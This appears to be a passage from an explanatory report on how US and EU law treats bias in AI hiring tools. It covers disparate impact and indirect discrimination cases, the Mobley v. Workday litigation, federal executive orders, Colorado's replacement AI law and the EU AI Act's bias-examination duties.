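Congress wrote the test into statute in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the gap between groups. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant wins if she identifies an alternative that would serve the employer with less effect on her group and the employer refuses to adopt it. That last step comes close to a duty to correct bias. For example, an applicant's lawyer might propose strong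 debiasing, which narrowed the gap in an experiment on biographies with almost no loss of accuracy.

The employer in the earlier example hires 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women because its records label them qualified. Under a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a gap is suspicious if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of another's. Here the women's rate is half the men's. (Hiring 50 men and 40 women would just pass.) The employer then has to defend its labels, and saying that society caused the gap won't help. It will probably lose if the labels come from managers who underrated women, and probably win if they measure skills that the job requires, even if unjust schooling produced the difference in skills.

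Accuracy is a much weaker defence when a decision openly uses group membership. In Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), a public employer made women contribute 14.84% more than men to its pension fund because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the statistic, but the Supreme Court still found the practice unlawful because the law protects individuals, and many women don't live longer than the average man.

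### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact in US law, and neither requires intent. Directive 2006/54, on equality between women and men at work, defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule that would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives apply the same idea to race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

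An early case, Bilka-Kaufhaus (1986), concerned a German department store that excluded most part-time workers from its pension scheme. Most of the excluded workers were women. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoons and Saturdays. The European Court of Justice ruled that the exclusion could be justified only if it served a real business need and was necessary to meet that need. An employer with a biased screening program would face the same test, and would struggle to argue that it needs to reproduce its managers' mistakes.

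The Court has also rejected accurate statistics as a reason for treating the sexes differently. An EU directive had let insurers charge men and women different prices if sound actuarial data supported the difference. In Test-Achats (2011) the Court struck that exception down, and since December 2012 insurers have had to ignore sex when they price new contracts.

A discrimination claim is harder to prove than to state. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate, but she may be unable to get those facts. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer, applied twice for the same post at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. The Court held in 2012 that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else, though a judge could count the company's silence against it. A woman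 whom a program ranked 160th may not even know that it ranked the applicants.

### When a correction is itself discrimination

In the United States, it is probably illegal to add half a point to every woman's score to offset the managers' underrating, as the developer did in the earlier screening case. The 1991 statute forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, sex, religion or national origin. It is debatable whether an algorithm's ranking counts as such a test, but either way, a man who loses an interview because of the adjustment can sue for disparate treatment. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to bring such a claim.

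The leading case on correcting for racial disparities is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven gave its firefighters exams for promotion, and on the lieutenants' exam 58% of white candidates passed but only 32% of Black ones. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw the results out. White firefighters who had passed and one Hispanic colleague sued and won. The Court ruled that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact, and that a statistical gap alone wasn't enough. Justice Scalia warned in a separate opinion of a coming "war between disparate impact and equal protection".

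The Court said in Ricci that employers may consider fairness to every group while they design a test, before anybody takes it. By that reasoning, a developer designing a hiring program can replace managers' ratings with sales figures, or drop a predictor that adds little accuracy and excludes many women, because the program will treat every applicant by the same rule. The internal edit that Karvonen and Marks tested is harder to classify. It applies one formula to every résumé, but the developer needs race or gender labels to find the direction that the formula removes.

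European law sets different limits on preferential hiring. In Kalanke (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen law that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men wherever women held less than half the posts. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar preference that allowed exceptions for reasons specific to an individual man. In Abrahamsson (2000), it refused to let Swedish universities appoint a woman over a clearly better qualified man. A program that enforced equal hiring rates regardless of applicants' records would probably fail on the same grounds. This is the main legal point behind Poe and El Mestari's complaint that equal rates work like a quota.

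### Mobley v. Workday

Those rules bind employers. Mobley v. Workday, which began in 2023 in a federal court in California, is the main test of whether they also apply to the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

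In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains the theory. Workday's customers may have handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which could make Workday their agent and expose it to the same liability. Workday isn't an employment agency, because it doesn't recruit candidates for employers.

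On May 16, 2025, the court allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the court treated the use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a single policy. The legal standard at that stage is low. Workday later argued that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law that way.

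A ruling in June 2026 went mostly against Workday. Judge Rita Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's headquarters in California. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their work history. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This reply doesn't address the claim about proxies, since a program can penalise a gap caused by an illness without any record of the illness.

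The court in the Workday case has not yet considered whether the software discriminates. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked it to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people. Workday also argues that each customer chooses whether to switch the features on, and that the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data in the case contains no ages.

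Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This shows little either way, because most applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the rates at which older and younger applicants advanced at each kind of employer. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins them, thousands of applicants would have to sue individually, and few would find that worthwhile over a single rejection.

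### The federal government changes sides

While Mobley's case moved forward, the federal government turned against disparate impact, the doctrine his case relies on. In Executive Order 14281, of April 23, 2025, President Trump set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had supported Mobley in court, told its staff to close charges that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 1991 statute remains in force, so private plaintiffs can still sue employers, but without the help of government investigators.

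A second order, Executive Order 14319 of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be politically neutral and to be truthful when users ask for facts. Vendors may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures, as Gemini had done in 2024. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. The order covers only federal purchasing, so developers that don't sell to the government don't have to follow it.

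According to Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

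The FTC responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposal approved 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output against their reasonable expectations, even if it does so to comply with state law. The company could avoid this by truthfully disclosing the model's aims. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* notes that a company might have to suppress a correct result to comply with Colorado's law, and would then risk action by the FTC.

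In a joint comment, EFF (2026) and other digital rights groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency can't override state laws that Congress has left in place.

### What the states require

Colorado's 2024 law would have been the broadest American attempt to require correction, because it gave developers and deployers a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. The Department alleged that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The state's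 attorney general confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public services (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*). xAI's lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state scheduled an October 26 hearing on detailed rules (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

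Under the new law, the employer in the screening case would have to tell the woman beforehand that it uses a program, and explain the program's role within 30 days of rejecting her. She could then ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply default to the program's output. This is a better safeguard than having someone skim the top 40 names, but it applies only after she has been rejected and requested it. She could also have false personal data corrected, but that right excludes opinions and scores, so it probably wouldn't cover her managers' unfair ratings. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature budgeted for less than half of one extra employee for enforcement.

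The replacement also settles a point Mobley has left open. If an automated decision breaks Colorado's existing discrimination law, a court can hold both the developer and the deployer liable, in proportion to their fault. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault because it never compared the program's results for women and men. The developer owes $70,000, and a contract that makes the employer cover that sum is void. A developer isn't liable if the employer used the program in a way the developer neither intended nor marketed.

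A company in Colorado also cannot defend itself by saying that it relied on an automated tool. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. New York City's audit law requires employers to publish an annual audit that compares selection rates between groups, but it doesn't require them to change anything if the gap is large.

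### Protecting accuracy or protecting the baseline

Supporters of the federal position see it as a defence of truth. An employer who buys a screening program expects the best available prediction. If the records are accurate and the developer has made the program recommend equal numbers of men and women, some of the women it recommends are less qualified than men it rejects. The buyer didn't ask for that and can't see it. They have the same concern about the altered pictures of the Founding Fathers.

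Critics can reply that the policy treats existing records as the truth. A ranking of applicants predicts something the developer chose, such as managers' ratings, so it isn't true or false in the way that a date is. A model does well on a bias-preserving metric by matching those ratings. On this reading, a rule against altering outputs makes present conditions the baseline and treats every departure from them as a distortion.

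The first reading is persuasive for factual questions and hidden adjustments, but it doesn't support leaving biased programs alone. Removing the managers' half-point error makes the ranking more accurate, as does stopping a model from exaggerating the gap in its data. The conflict arises when the records are right and a developer departs from them for fairness. Even then, the FTC's objection is to deception, so an employer that knows about the adjustment has little basis for complaint. The rejected man might have one, but it belongs under discrimination law, where Ricci already protects him.

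Colorado's retreat also weakens the FTC's example, because the new statute doesn't require anyone to change a model's output. Any remaining pressure to do so comes from ordinary discrimination law, which is much older than machine learning. If avoiding liability under that law counts as suppressing the truth, the FTC's argument applies well beyond AI.

### The EU's duty to look for bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to explicitly requiring developers to correct bias. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must examine their data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently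 representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

A developer can't satisfy Article 10 of the EU AI Act by saying that its data reflects society. Ten years of managers' ratings can represent those managers' opinions perfectly and still be biased, and the Act's preamble names historical data as a source of bias that systems may perpetuate and amplify. But the Act doesn't specify how equal the results must be or which fairness metric to use, so a developer could examine the ratings, apply a bias-preserving metric and report no problem. Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

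Looking for bias often requires the data that privacy law protects most. A developer can't compare results for ethnic groups without knowing or estimating people's ethnicity, and the EU's data protection regulation generally forbids processing such information. Sex and age aren't on its list of sensitive categories. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for high-risk systems where the processing was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer had to show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It also had to keep the information secure, share it with nobody and delete it after correcting the bias.

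In November 2025, the European Commission proposed widening this exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The proposal moved the exception into a new Article 4a and opened it to deployers and to developers of systems that aren't high-risk. It also lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Council and Parliament both restored the stricter wording in their negotiating positions. Wider access matters most for employers, who can test a program on their own applicants in a way that its developer can't.

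The Omnibus also postponed the duties. EU institutions reached a political agreement on the delay in May 2026 (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), and the amendment entered into force on July 27. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices will apply from August 2, 2028. Until then, European applicants have to rely mainly on the equality directives and data protection law.

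### Duties of developers and deployers

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| US employment law | Liable if a court treats it as the employer's agent, as Mobley argues | Must justify practices that exclude one group more than another |
| US federal purchasing rules | Must supply language models that are truthful and neutral | Agencies must put those terms in their contracts |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Must document intended uses, training data and known limits, and pays for its share of any unlawful discrimination | Must notify applicants, explain rejections and offer human review, and pays for its own share |
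| EU equality directives | Usually has no direct duty to an applicant it doesn't employ | Must justify neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring | Must examine data for bias, correct it and design the system for human oversight | Must follow instructions, assign trained overseers, monitor the system and tell applicants about it |

EU rules could make it hard for a job applicant to get redress, because the developer will have the duty to correct the data, but she will usually have to sue the employer, which may never have seen the data. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make damages claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025. An employer can protect itself by insisting on test results before it buys a program. If it substantially modifies a high-risk program or sells it under its own name, it takes on the developer's duties.
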